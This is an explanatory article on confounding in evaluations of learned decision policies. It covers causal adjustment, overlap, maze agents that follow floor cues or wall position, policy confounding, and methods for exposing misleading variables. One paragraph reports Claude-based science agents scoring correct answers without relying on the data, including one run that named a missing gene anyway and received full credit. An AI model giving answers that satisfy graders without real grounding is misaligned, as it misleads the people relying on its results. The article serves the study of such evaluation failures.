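# Confounding and spurious competence in evaluations of learned decision policies

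## What it means for a policy's skill to be confounded

A learned policy is a rule, acquired from data or trial and error, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Examples include a self-driving car turning camera images into steering and braking, a program playing a video game, a language model deciding when to search the web, and a hospital tool recommending a dose from a patient's chart. The people who build and buy such systems need to know how good the policy is, and in practice they rely on a score.

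Confounding is one reason a good score can mislead. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. If a common cause links a policy's choices to success, the policy can do well in an evaluation without having the skill the evaluation is meant to measure. This is spurious competence, and it disappears once the misleading cue or biased record is no longer linked to success.

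### How evaluators score a policy

The most direct way to measure a policy's skill is to run it and count how often it succeeds. This is closed-loop testing, because each action changes what the policy observes next. The success rate estimates the policy value, the average outcome if the policy made the decisions. Running a policy can be slow and expensive, and it can be dangerous when the policy brakes cars or doses patients. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites a survey of trials for drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016, in which the median cost was $41,117 per patient.

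An easier method is to give the policy observations from a recording of an expert and check whether it picks the same actions. This is called open-loop testing, because the policy's choices don't affect the later observations, which are already recorded. The test measures how closely the policy resembles the expert, but a policy can resemble an expert without matching the expert's results. In a worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues, a physician chooses between two treatments using something about the patient that the learning system cannot see, and patients recover at a rate of 0.5 + α. A copy that gives each treatment exactly as often as the physician does, but cannot use that factor to decide who gets which, reaches only 0.5 + 0.5α.

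The third method, off-policy evaluation, uses records of past decisions and their outcomes to estimate what a new policy would have achieved. It needs neither a live test nor an expert worth imitating. The decision-maker whose choices generated the records, often a human, is called the behaviour policy. The method is attractive in medicine and criminal justice, where records are plentiful and experiments are hard to arrange.

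Each method yields a score, but treating that score as a measure of skill requires a further assumption. With a live test, the evaluator assumes that whatever the policy responded to will continue to accompany success outside the test. With an expert recording, the evaluator assumes that the policy chose the expert's action for reasons that will keep producing good actions. With records of past decisions, the evaluator assumes that the cases that received one action were comparable to those that received another. These are causal assumptions about what would happen if something were different, so a tally of what did happen cannot settle them.

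Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove a version of this point for AI agents that analyse scientific data. For any run in which an agent reached the correct answer, one can describe two agents that would have produced exactly that run but would respond differently if the data changed. One would follow the new data, and the other would repeat its old answer. A grader who sees only the original run cannot tell them apart and must give them the same mark. The problem also arises in practice. On 18 questions about single-cell biology, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Only 41% of their runs were correct and also responded properly when Zhang and Li removed or reversed the evidence. In one run, the agent noticed that the relevant gene was missing from the dataset, named it anyway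 as "the only option left", and got full credit.

### Seeing an action and setting it

The simplest case of confounding has three variables. X is the action, Y is the outcome, and U is a cause of both.

```
              U  (severity of illness)
             / \
            v   v
            X → Y
  (treatment)   (survival)
```

The arrow from X to Y represents the effect the evaluator wants to know. Even if that effect is absent, X and Y will tend to move together because U affects both. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of bad weather that nobody logged, which affects both whether a driver brakes and whether an accident follows. The path from X through U to Y is a back-door path, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as any path that begins with an arrow pointing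 into the action.

"Common cause" is good enough for most purposes, though statisticians have found it surprisingly hard to define a confounder precisely. One proposed definition is any variable that changes the estimated effect when controlled for. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) rejects that as too loose and proposes instead a variable, fixed before the action, that is a "member of some minimally sufficient adjustment set". Controlling for all the variables in such a set removes the bias, but leaving any of them out makes the set insufficient. A variable that can reduce the bias but never helps to eliminate it is only a "surrogate confounder". For example, if a hospital records how many drugs a patient was already taking but not how severe the illness was, the drug count might be a surrogate confounder.

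The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation that separates effects from association. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome among cases in which the action happened to be x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of the outcome if somebody set the action to x from outside. The situation can be described with three equations. The first produces U, the second computes X from U, and the third computes Y from X and U. Conditioning on X = x leaves the equations unchanged and selects the cases in which the second one returned x. Those cases are not typical, because the value of X carries information about U. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the do-operator as replacing the equation for X with a constant. The other equations stay the same, so U keeps its ordinary distribution and X no longer depends on it.

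Deploying a policy is an intervention in the same sense. Bareinboim and colleagues write do(π) for the operation that removes the rule by which people used to choose X and puts the policy π in its place. For a single decision, with s standing for what the policy observes beforehand, the policy value is

V(π) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_x π(x | s) E[Y | s, do(X = x)].

The last term is the expected value of Y when X is set by intervention. A log of past decisions instead gives E[Y | s, X = x], the expected value of Y when X is merely observed to equal x. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate the first quantity from the second.

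### The adjustment formula

The step is possible when the records include the common cause. Call the recorded variable Z, and compare two averages:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) P(z)

The lower line is the adjustment formula. Both lines use the same outcome rates within each group z and differ only in how they weight the groups. Seeing x weights each group by its share of the cases that received x, while setting x weights it by its share of the whole population, because an action imposed from outside applies to everyone regardless of group. The two agree whenever P(z | x) = P(z), meaning the past decision-maker's choices carried no information about Z.

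The formula is correct under two conditions. First, setting X must not change the distribution of Z, which holds if Z was fixed before the action. Second, within each group, the cases that received x must be comparable with those that did not, so that P(Y | do(x), z) equals P(Y | x, z). In the diagram, Z must block every back-door path from X to Y without blocking the causal path. If treatment works by lowering blood pressure, for example, adjusting for blood pressure after treatment will remove part of the effect. To justify comparability, analysts often assume that there is no unmeasured confounder, meaning that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

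A causal quantity is identified when assumptions like these are strong enough that one can compute it from the available data. It is not identified if the causal question has different answers in two possible worlds that satisfy the same assumptions and would generate the same data. In that case, no analysis of the data can determine which answer is right.

The formula also needs overlap: every action under assessment must occur, with positive probability, in every group z that the population contains. Without overlap, the formula needs P(Y | x, z) for cases that do not exist. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical clinic where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone younger than 0.8 and treatment 0 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4, and under treatment 1 if they are younger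 than 0.4 − Δ. If Δ is 0.1, giving everybody treatment 0 would cure 40%, and giving everybody treatment 1 would cure 30%. But the recorded recovery rates are 0% for treatment 0, which went only to patients too old to recover, and 37.5% for treatment 1. Recording every patient's age would not correct this, because the formula needs the recovery rate under treatment 0 for patients younger than 0.8, and none of them received it.

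Thin coverage is a milder problem, in which past decision-makers tried an action in some group so rarely that the estimate for it is little better than a guess. Liao and colleagues point out that searching for the best policy tends to make this worse by favouring actions with few examples behind them. They rightly treat coverage and confounding as separate problems, because more records of the same kind will eventually fix thin coverage but won't reduce confounding.

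### Cue confounding

Confounding can enter an evaluation in two places, one of which is what the policy responds to. In cue confounding, the policy acts on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test but does not determine it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a case of confounding in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In one version, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a marker from a web index, and no mathematics problem did. The tag had no effect on whether a search was useful, but question type was a common cause of both, determining whether the tag appeared and whether searching helped.

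After training, the researchers gave the agent school mathematics problems from a separate collection, each with and without the tag. The agent searched the web on 40.1% of the problems when they were tagged and 0.9% when they were not. Since nothing else differed, the tag caused the difference of 39.2 percentage points. Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, because an agent can make a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. Grading only the final answers would therefore have revealed little of the tag's effect.

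When Yang and colleagues attached programming tags to the mathematics problems, the agent did not develop a comparable habit of calling Python on factual questions. It had also made little progress on the mathematics during training, and they conclude that an agent comes to rely on a cue only once it has learned to use the associated tool well. The training set was small and artificial, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial systems. The experiment does show that ordinary reward for correct answers can teach a policy to act on an irrelevant cue. The same thing happens in a simpler setting when a maze agent finds its reward by the type of floor, grass or sand, rather than by the reward's location.

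### Value confounding

Confounding can also occur in the evidence about the policy. In value confounding, the estimate of how well a policy would do is biased because past decisions and outcomes share an unrecorded cause. This can happen even when the policy uses no misleading cue, as with a simple policy like "never treat".

In the standard example, which comes from medicine, experienced doctors treat aggressively when they sense a serious underlying condition (*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Seriously ill patients do worse under any treatment, so aggressive treatment is correlated with bad outcomes in the records, even where it helps. What the doctor sensed may not be in the chart. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with a doctor's "clinical intuition", which biases standard estimates of a new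 policy's value because they cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the influence of whatever prompted it.

Suppose that half of all patients are severely ill and that the hospital does not record severity. Mild patients survive with probability 0.9 and severe patients with probability 0.5, whether or not they are treated. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Out of 1,000 patients, the expected number of survivors is 290 among the 500 treated and 410 among the 500 untreated.

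| | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 410 (82%) |

The hospital's analyst has only the bottom row, which shows survival of 0.58 with treatment and 0.82 without. Overall survival under the doctors is 0.70, since 700 of the 1,000 patients live. The analyst takes 0.82 as the value of a policy that never treats and concludes that this policy would beat the doctors by 12 percentage points. Its true value is 0.70, the same as theirs, because treatment has no effect. The apparent gain arises entirely because four in five untreated patients were mild cases to begin with.

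If severity were recorded, the adjustment formula would correct this. The untreated survival rates are 0.5 for severe patients and 0.9 for mild ones, and each group is half of the population, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Overlap also holds, since the doctors treated some patients in each group and left others untreated.

Without data on severity, the value of "never treat" is not identified, because hospitals where the policy has different values could produce the same bottom row. In one such hospital, all patients are alike and the doctors decide by tossing a coin. Treatment is harmful there, with a survival probability of 0.58 for treated patients and 0.82 for untreated ones, so the gain of 12 points is real. In another, half of the patients are again severe and the doctors again treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild cases, but treatment raises survival among the severe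 from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowers it among the mild from 0.95 to 0.90. Of the 500 untreated patients, 30 severe and 380 mild ones survive, for the same total of 410, and the treated row is also unchanged. In that hospital, "never treat" has a value of 0.625, and 75 more patients per 1,000 would die than under the doctors' decisions. The same records are therefore compatible with a policy that is much better than the doctors, no better, or much worse. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge of how the doctors decided or at least, as in sensitivity analysis, a limit on how strong the hidden cause could be.

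The bias can also make a new policy look worse than it is. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, an unrecorded stocking error affects both whether an inventory manager reorders and whether the day is profitable. The records show the same average profit, 0.1 a day, for every combination of stock level and order, as if ordering made no difference. A simple rule that bases the order on the stock level, unaffected by the error, would earn 0.82 a day. When decisions are made in sequence, the bias can also accumulate, because a biased estimate of one step feeds into the estimate of the step before it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the estimation error can grow with the length of the sequence.

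### What randomisation repairs and what more data cannot

The statistician Ronald Fisher encountered this problem in farming in the 1920s. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, farmers tended to apply pesticides to the best parts of their land, and the treated crops did better at the end of the season. Fisher's solution was to assign the treatment to plots at random.

Random allocation cuts the arrow from U to X. If a coin flip determines who gets treatment in the hospital above, severe patients make up half of the treated group and half of the untreated group, apart from chance imbalances, and survival is near 0.70 in both. This works even if nobody has measured severity or thought of it. Randomisation physically carries out the intervention that the do-operator represents, so P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)). Larger trials are better because chance imbalances shrink as the trial grows.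 However, nobody can ethically assign people to smoke, and a trial estimates the effect only for the kind of patients it enrolled.

A larger set of ordinary records brings no such improvement. With 1,000 patients, the analyst's 95% confidence interval for survival without treatment runs from about 0.79 to 0.85. With 100,000, it runs from about 0.817 to 0.823. Both intervals miss the true value of 0.70, and the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, not for bias from confounding. More sophisticated methods do not help either if they use the same recorded variables. *Should They Shoot?* (2026) reviews modern estimators of treatment effects, from tree-based methods to neural networks, and observes that with an unobserved confounder they all learn the same biased effect.

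Machine-learning practitioners trust testing on held-out data more than any other check, and it does correct one real bias. An analyst who tries a hundred policies on one set of records and reports the best result will tend to overestimate that policy's performance, because it won partly by luck. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another corrects this, provided the underlying estimates are otherwise unbiased. Confounding breaks that condition. If the hospital's records are split at random, untreated survival is about 0.82 in both halves, because the same doctors chose which kinds of patients to treat in each. A model that predicts 58% survival for treated patients and 82% for untreated ones will therefore pass the held-out test almost perfectly. Its predictions are correct for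 patients treated as these doctors chose, but it is an error to use them to predict what would happen if the doctors stopped treating.

Randomising the treatment does not remove cue confounding, because the experimenter needs to set the cue instead. Suppose a dosing policy responds to the brand of bedside monitor, which in one hospital happens to differ between the intensive-care ward and the others. A randomised trial in that hospital would give an unbiased estimate of the policy's value there, but it would not reveal that the policy depends on the monitor brand, and the estimate would be of little use to a hospital with a single brand. To find the dependence, an experimenter has to change the brand in the policy's input while holding the patient fixed, as Yang and colleagues did with their tag.

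## Maze agents that follow the floor or their own route

In a simulated maze, an experimenter can easily change one cue and hold everything else fixed by rewinding a run, moving one object and letting the agent continue from the same moment. Déletang and colleagues, safety researchers at DeepMind, built six small examples in grid worlds. Their agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success. The researchers studied only each agent's behaviour, as if they knew nothing about its training.

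### Floor type and pill position

In the grass-and-sand maze, the agent starts at the foot of a T and has to walk to whichever end of the crossbar holds a reward pill. Reaching either end finishes the run. In ordinary runs, the floor is always sand when the pill is on the left and grass when it is on the right. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A on only these two combinations and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position, so for B the floor carried no information about where the pill was.

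```
            C  (unobserved)
           / \
          v   v
          R   F
   (pill       (floor
  position)     type)
           \ /
            v
            T  (end the agent reaches)
```

C, whatever determines the maze's layout, causes both the pill position R and the floor type F. Only the arrows into T are uncertain. There is an arrow from R if the agent follows the pill, or from F if it follows the floor. Watching the agent finish beside the pill does not show which arrow exists, because the back-door path from R through C and F to T would produce the same pattern.

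To break the link, the researchers picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random and decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm. They then recorded where the agent finished. In other trials, they set the floor type at random. The probabilities below come from 1,000 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill happens to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
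| Goes left when the researchers set the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the researchers set the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers set the floor to grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right when the researchers set the floor to sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

In ordinary runs the two agents look equally good, but agent A has learned to choose an arm based on the floor, while agent B chooses based on where the pill is. Moving the pill from the right arm to the left raises A's probability of going left only from 0.527 to 0.536, but raises B's from 0.004 to 0.996. Changing the floor from sand to grass shifts A's probability of going left by 0.98 and B's by 0.01.

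In the published results, agent A goes left on grass, but in the published description of its training, the pill is on the right when the floor is grass. One of the two must have its labels swapped. This does not affect the conclusion, since A's choice depends on the floor either way.

B's figure of 0.996 may well reflect a perfect record rather than occasional failures. Déletang and colleagues estimated each probability from counts with a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary run for each possible outcome. An agent that went left in all 250 runs would therefore score 251/252, or 0.996. The researchers gave no confidence intervals, but with this many runs chance cannot account for a gap between 0.536 and 0.996.

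### Why ordinary runs cannot separate the agents

The floor type F blocks the back-door path, so the adjustment formula ought to recover the effect of the pill from ordinary runs. Here are the observed probability and the adjusted one for the left arm, written l:

P(T = l | R = l) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) P(F = f | R = l)

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) P(F = f)

The observed probability weights each floor by P(F | R), its share among mazes with the pill on the left. Floor and pill position match perfectly, so sand has weight 1 and grass has weight 0. The adjusted probability weights each floor by P(F), which is one half for both. Calculating it therefore requires P(T = l | F = grass, R = l), the agent's behaviour on grass with the pill on the left, and no ordinary run contains that combination.

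This is a failure of overlap, and it leaves the answer wide open. Write x for the missing probability. Both agents go left with probability 0.996 on sand with the pill on the left, so for both of them

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × x = 0.498 + 0.5x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the ordinary runs are consistent with any value between 0.498 and 0.998. Agent B is at the top of that range because it goes to the pill on either floor, and Agent A is near the bottom because it walks away from the pill on the other floor. Software can hide this difference if an analyst applies a flat prior without thinking about it. A flat prior assigns probability 0.5 to a case with no data, so both agents would get about 0.75, which is too low for Agent B and too high for Agent A.

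Moving the pill creates the missing combinations, so the formula then works. A's result is 0.536 rather than exactly one half most likely because slightly more than half the runs happened to have the floor on which A goes left. An agent that ignores the pill goes left as often as the floor sends it left, so its results for the left and right pill should add up to about 1, and A's add up to 1.009.

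### A test set with every reward in the south

A test set can also be too narrow to include the revealing cases. In another of the DeepMind examples, an agent has to collect a reward in a square room. The researchers trained one agent, again called A, with rewards anywhere in the room, and another, B, with rewards only in the southern quadrant. In test rooms with the reward in the southern quadrant, A collected it with probability 0.988 and B with probability 0.965.

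Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward in 1,000 runs for each agent. A's success rate stayed between 0.985 and 0.988 wherever the reward was. B's was 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. If all four quadrants were equally common in use, B would succeed about 61% of the time overall, but still only 23% of the time in the north. The researchers attribute the decline to distance from the southern quadrant. That fits the poor result in the north, but it does not explain why B did 20 percentage points worse in the east than in the west.

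The problem in this example is distribution shift, because the test covers only the cases that B trained on. The causal graph has no hidden common cause, only a single arrow from the reward's location to success. The remedy is still to intervene on the reward's location, because no sample from the restricted test set will have a reward in the north. Testing every position would take too long in a larger world, so the researchers propose dividing the space into regions, estimating success in each, and subdividing the regions where the agent does badly.

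### Links that the policy itself creates

In the grass-and-sand maze, the designers built the misleading link into the layouts. A policy can also create such a link by behaving consistently. In another example from Déletang and colleagues, the reward lies behind a door that is open in some runs and closed in others, and a key opens it. One agent, trained with both kinds of door, collected the key in 99.8% of runs with a closed door and 51.3% of runs with an open one. In ordinary runs, it reached the reward with probability 0.974 when it had taken the key and 0.989 when it had not, so the key appeared useless. But the estimated probability of success is 0.979 if an intervention makes the agent take the key and 0.497 if an intervention prevents it.

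The state of the door is a confounder because it affects both whether the agent reaches the reward and whether it takes the key. It affects the latter only because this agent's policy makes key collection depend on the door. If an analyst used a log of these runs that omitted the door to estimate the value of the policy "never fetch the key", the estimate would be 0.989, about twice the true value. A dependence created by the agent's own policy can therefore also produce value confounding.

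In the floor-memory maze, an agent's own policy creates a link that acts as a cue. A tile of grass or sand at the start indicates whether the reward is at the left or right end of a T-maze with a wide corridor. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight by the time it reaches the junction. Déletang and colleagues compared an agent that had internal memory with one that did not. In ordinary runs, the agent with memory chose the correct end with probability 0.996 for both cues. The agent without memory did so with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand, which seems impossible without remembering the tile.

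The researchers suspected that the memoryless agent was using the wall. An agent that heads for the left wall when it sees grass, and then follows whichever wall is beside it, carries the information in its position. To test this, they let each agent see the cue and walk most of the corridor, then pushed it across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory returned and still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The memoryless agent now followed the wrong wall, and its probability of success fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand.

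In this maze, the cue on the floor determines where the reward is and, through the policy, where the agent walks. Because of this common cause, the agent's position predicts the reward very well. If the agent wandered at random, its position in the corridor would predict nothing. The memoryless agent could store the cue only in its position. More surprisingly, agents with a working memory can also end up using their position to store the cue.

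### Policy confounding

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this mechanism policy confounding and defined it mathematically in *Bad Habits*. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for each step. The agent always observes its location. It can also remember past observations, so it can still use the signal when it chooses a goal.

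A full description of the situation, s, contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. A state representation Φ(s) keeps some of those variables and discards the others. Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if what it keeps is enough to predict the reward for each action and the probabilities of what comes next, in every possible state. The condition for the reward is

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) for every state s and action a.

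In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation has two variables, the initial signal and the current location. An agent at the green goal receives a reward of +1 if the signal was green and −1 if it was purple, so location alone does not determine the reward.

A representation is policy-Markov, or π-Markov for a policy π, if it meets the same conditions in the states that π visits and for the actions that π takes. This weaker requirement allows an agent following the best policy to forget the signal. The best policy goes up at the start after a green signal and down after a purple one, and then takes the shortest path to the goal. From the first step onward, an agent on the upper path must have seen green, so its location alone is enough to predict every later reward correctly. This works only if the two paths do not overlap, because an agent in a shared cell could have seen either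 signal.

Policy confounding occurs when observing the retained variables and setting them lead to different predictions. For the reward, that means

R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

for some state and action. Under the best policy, seeing an agent at the green goal means a reward of +1. If an experimenter places the agent at the green goal, the reward may be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour. The policy is what connects signal and location, and the intervention removes its influence.

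Suau and colleagues prove that the policy has confounded a policy-Markov representation whenever that representation uses fewer variables than a minimal Markov one. They argue by contradiction. If observing variables and setting them always gave the same predictions, the smaller representation would predict correctly in all states, including those the policy never visits, so it would be Markov. This contradicts the definition of a minimal Markov representation, which has no unnecessary variables.

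A confounded representation can also contain variables that have nothing to do with the task. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the same steps, the number of steps so far determines its position. It could then choose every action from the step count without observing the maze.

The theorem shows that a representation without the signal is good enough for the best policy. Suau and colleagues tested whether training actually leads a network to drop the signal, which the theorem does not establish.

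### The icy maze

The agents trained in the ordinary maze with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from runs of its current policy. During training, they were repeatedly evaluated in a version with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes an agent on the upper path slide to the lower one and vice versa. The correct goal is still the one that matches the signal's colour, so an agent that remembers the signal can walk back, while an agent that relies on its location will go to the wrong goal and receive a reward of −1 instead of +1.

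Suau and colleagues plot the average return, the total reward per run, throughout training. At first the return rises both with and without ice. As the agents settle on their routes, the return in the icy maze begins to fall, while performance in the ordinary maze stays good. The agents could cope with the ice earlier in training and then lost the ability. Testing the finished policy in the ordinary maze would not have revealed this, however many runs were used, because the policy re-creates the link between signal and location in every run.

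To check that the lost signal was the reason, the researchers fed the network the same sequence of observations twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour, and measured how much its choice of action changed. Before training, the signal made almost no difference anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect at the far end of the upper path, where the agent has to choose a goal. This effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. Over the same period, the signal's effect in the starting cell grew, as the agents went from remembering the signal to using it once and forgetting it.

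Suau and colleagues call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalisation, which means competence on routes that the original environment allows but the policy does not normally take. They distinguish it from coping with a changed environment. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee by a direct corridor and visits the printer room only to make copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. A wet floor would be a new condition for this robot, but the route through the printer room was always available. The ice changes the maze, but it is meant to force the agent onto paths that it could have taken before.

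The same decline appeared in two other grid worlds. In Key2Door, an agent picks up a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In the evaluation, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, a sign forces the agent from its usual top row to the bottom one. Diversion does not require memory, since the agent sees its row at every step. During training, it learns to ignore the row because it never leaves the top one.

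### Remedies and where they fail

The remedies that Suau and colleagues suggest all expose the agent to a wider range of routes. One is to train on old experience as well as new. DQN, an algorithm that stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them, still did well in all three altered worlds long after it had found the best route. Its performance depended on the size of the buffer. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN generalised with a buffer of 100,000 steps but deteriorated with one of 10,000, because a small buffer soon contains only runs from recent, nearly identical policies.

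Another remedy is to make the agent act randomly some of the time. DQN with the small buffer recovered when it continued to take random actions 10% of the time. PPO stopped deteriorating in the Frozen T-Maze when the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Random actions were not enough in Key2Door, because an agent that starts beside the key will usually have it by the time it nears the door, even if some of its actions are random. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them will change which policy is best, since an agent that may stumble should keep further from the edge of a cliff. Suau and colleagues say they have no complete solution.

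A more targeted approach is to train on recoveries from the policy's own mistakes. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a navigation policy that receives views from cameras in the building as well as its own, so that it can tell which aisles have obstacles before it reaches them. In some runs it left a clear aisle and crossed to the opposite one. The policy had been using its own heading to decide whether to cross, so a slight turn at the start committed it to crossing. Its heading resulted from its earlier actions, much like the agent's position in the T-maze. The policy succeeded in 77.8% of 72 scenarios. After further training on counterfactual examples alone, its success rate was 75.0%, but when half of the extra training data were recoveries from the policy's own runs, the rate rose to 100%.

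Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, returned to the question of why PPO had failed and found part of the answer in a routine detail of the algorithm. PPO usually weights each action by its advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the agent would expect from its representation of the situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in the full state s. V(Φ(s)) is the average return over all states with the same representation Φ(s). Suau considers a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it holds the key, and supposes that its representation contains only its location. Moving right at the last location before the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits there, compared with 99.9% for an agent that chooses the best action 90%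 of the time.

If training uses the raw Q-values, the many visits with the key all reinforce "move right" and the few visits without it contribute zero, so the network can learn to ignore the key. With advantages, the random agent's move counts as +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so the rare visits without the key strongly discourage moving right. Suau proves that, in general, the size of the advantage is proportional to 1 − P(s, a | Φ(s)), so it shrinks for state-action combinations that are common under the current policy and grows for rare ones.

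Most versions of PPO then rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which undoes this weighting. In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on unscaled advantages did well in the altered versions of all three worlds, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. With the usual rescaling restored, PPO agents again did badly in the altered Key2Door. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

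This explains the earlier failure well, but the evidence for the remedy is narrow. Suau tested it only in the three worlds designed in the earlier work to expose the problem, and does not claim that it guarantees a causal representation. The proof also assumes that Q comes at least partly from the returns of actual runs, because a Q-value that the network estimates from location alone would ignore the same information. Weighting also cannot supply cases that never occur, and once the agent always has the key at the door, a visit without it has an advantage of −0.994 but a frequency of practically zero.

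### Finding the variable without suspecting it first

All of these tests depended on someone having the right hypothesis. The DeepMind analysts could see that the floor changed with the pill, and they guessed that the memoryless agent was using the wall. They acknowledge that forming such hypotheses takes ingenuity and a great deal of labour, and that it is unclear how to automate the process. Detecting a problem is easier than explaining it. The analysts needed to know only that agent A was supposed to follow the pill to test whether it did, and moving the pill showed that it did not, but they needed a separate guess to discover that A followed the floor.

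For tasks in which the agent's observations are already a short list of named features, *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) automated part of the search. The method first finds critical states, where the agent expects a higher return than in any state it could reach in one step, typically just before a reward. It also trains rival policies that each see only some of the features. From each critical state, it then creates altered environments by forcing one feature to a new value, and keeps those that the agent has rarely encountered. Gajcin and Dusparic set the threshold at states that occurred at most once in the agent's recorded experience.

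The method runs the original policy and its rivals for a few steps in each altered environment. It flags the state if the original does badly and a rival with fewer features does much better. Comparing the policies helps rule out changes that made the task impossible, since the rivals would fail at those too. If a rival succeeds because it lacks some feature, that feature was probably misleading the original.

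Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on two policies in which they had planted a fault. One drove a taxi and ignored the passenger's destination. It chose where to drop passengers using a description of the passenger, which usually matched the destination. The method found 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, one for each possible destination. The other policy drove through a junction by copying the car in front and ignoring the traffic light. The method found 2 critical states and flagged the one in which the light was red and the car in front drove on. After the researchers retrained both policies with the suggested features, the method flagged nothing.

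These results show that the procedure can work, but much of it was still manual. Gajcin and Dusparic trained rivals for 4 of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi task's five features, and for 3 of 64 in the traffic task. They chose those subsets knowing which fault they had planted, and they examined the flagged environments by hand to decide where the policy should use different features. The retraining for the traffic task also included cars that sometimes ran the red light, so the policy's improvement may not be due entirely to the choice of features. An agent that takes raw images as input has no such list of features from which to choose subsets.

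Another approach is to search for situations that expose a misleading variable without naming the variable in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner does well in most of the mazes. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes. Always running to the corner then loses at most α in average return. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking policy is an acceptable result.

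Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes with high regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the current policy's return. A mouse that goes to the corner wherever the cheese is has high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps presenting those mazes, without being told about corners, until the mouse changes its behaviour. They prove that a policy that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret also performs close to optimally on any mixture of the available mazes.

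The method helped but had limits. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent learned the intended goal in two of the three games only when about 10% of levels were revealing, and in the third only when about 1% were. In the corner game, every version of the adversary succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. When revealing mazes were rarer, the weaker adversaries failed to find them, since one type could only replay mazes that the generator had already produced. An adversary that could edit mazes succeeded even when the generator never produced a revealing one, if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. In a more complex game with keys and chests, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best achievable return from experience, because its estimates were poor. The method also requires a simulator that can produce the revealing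 situations and a reward that remains correct in them.

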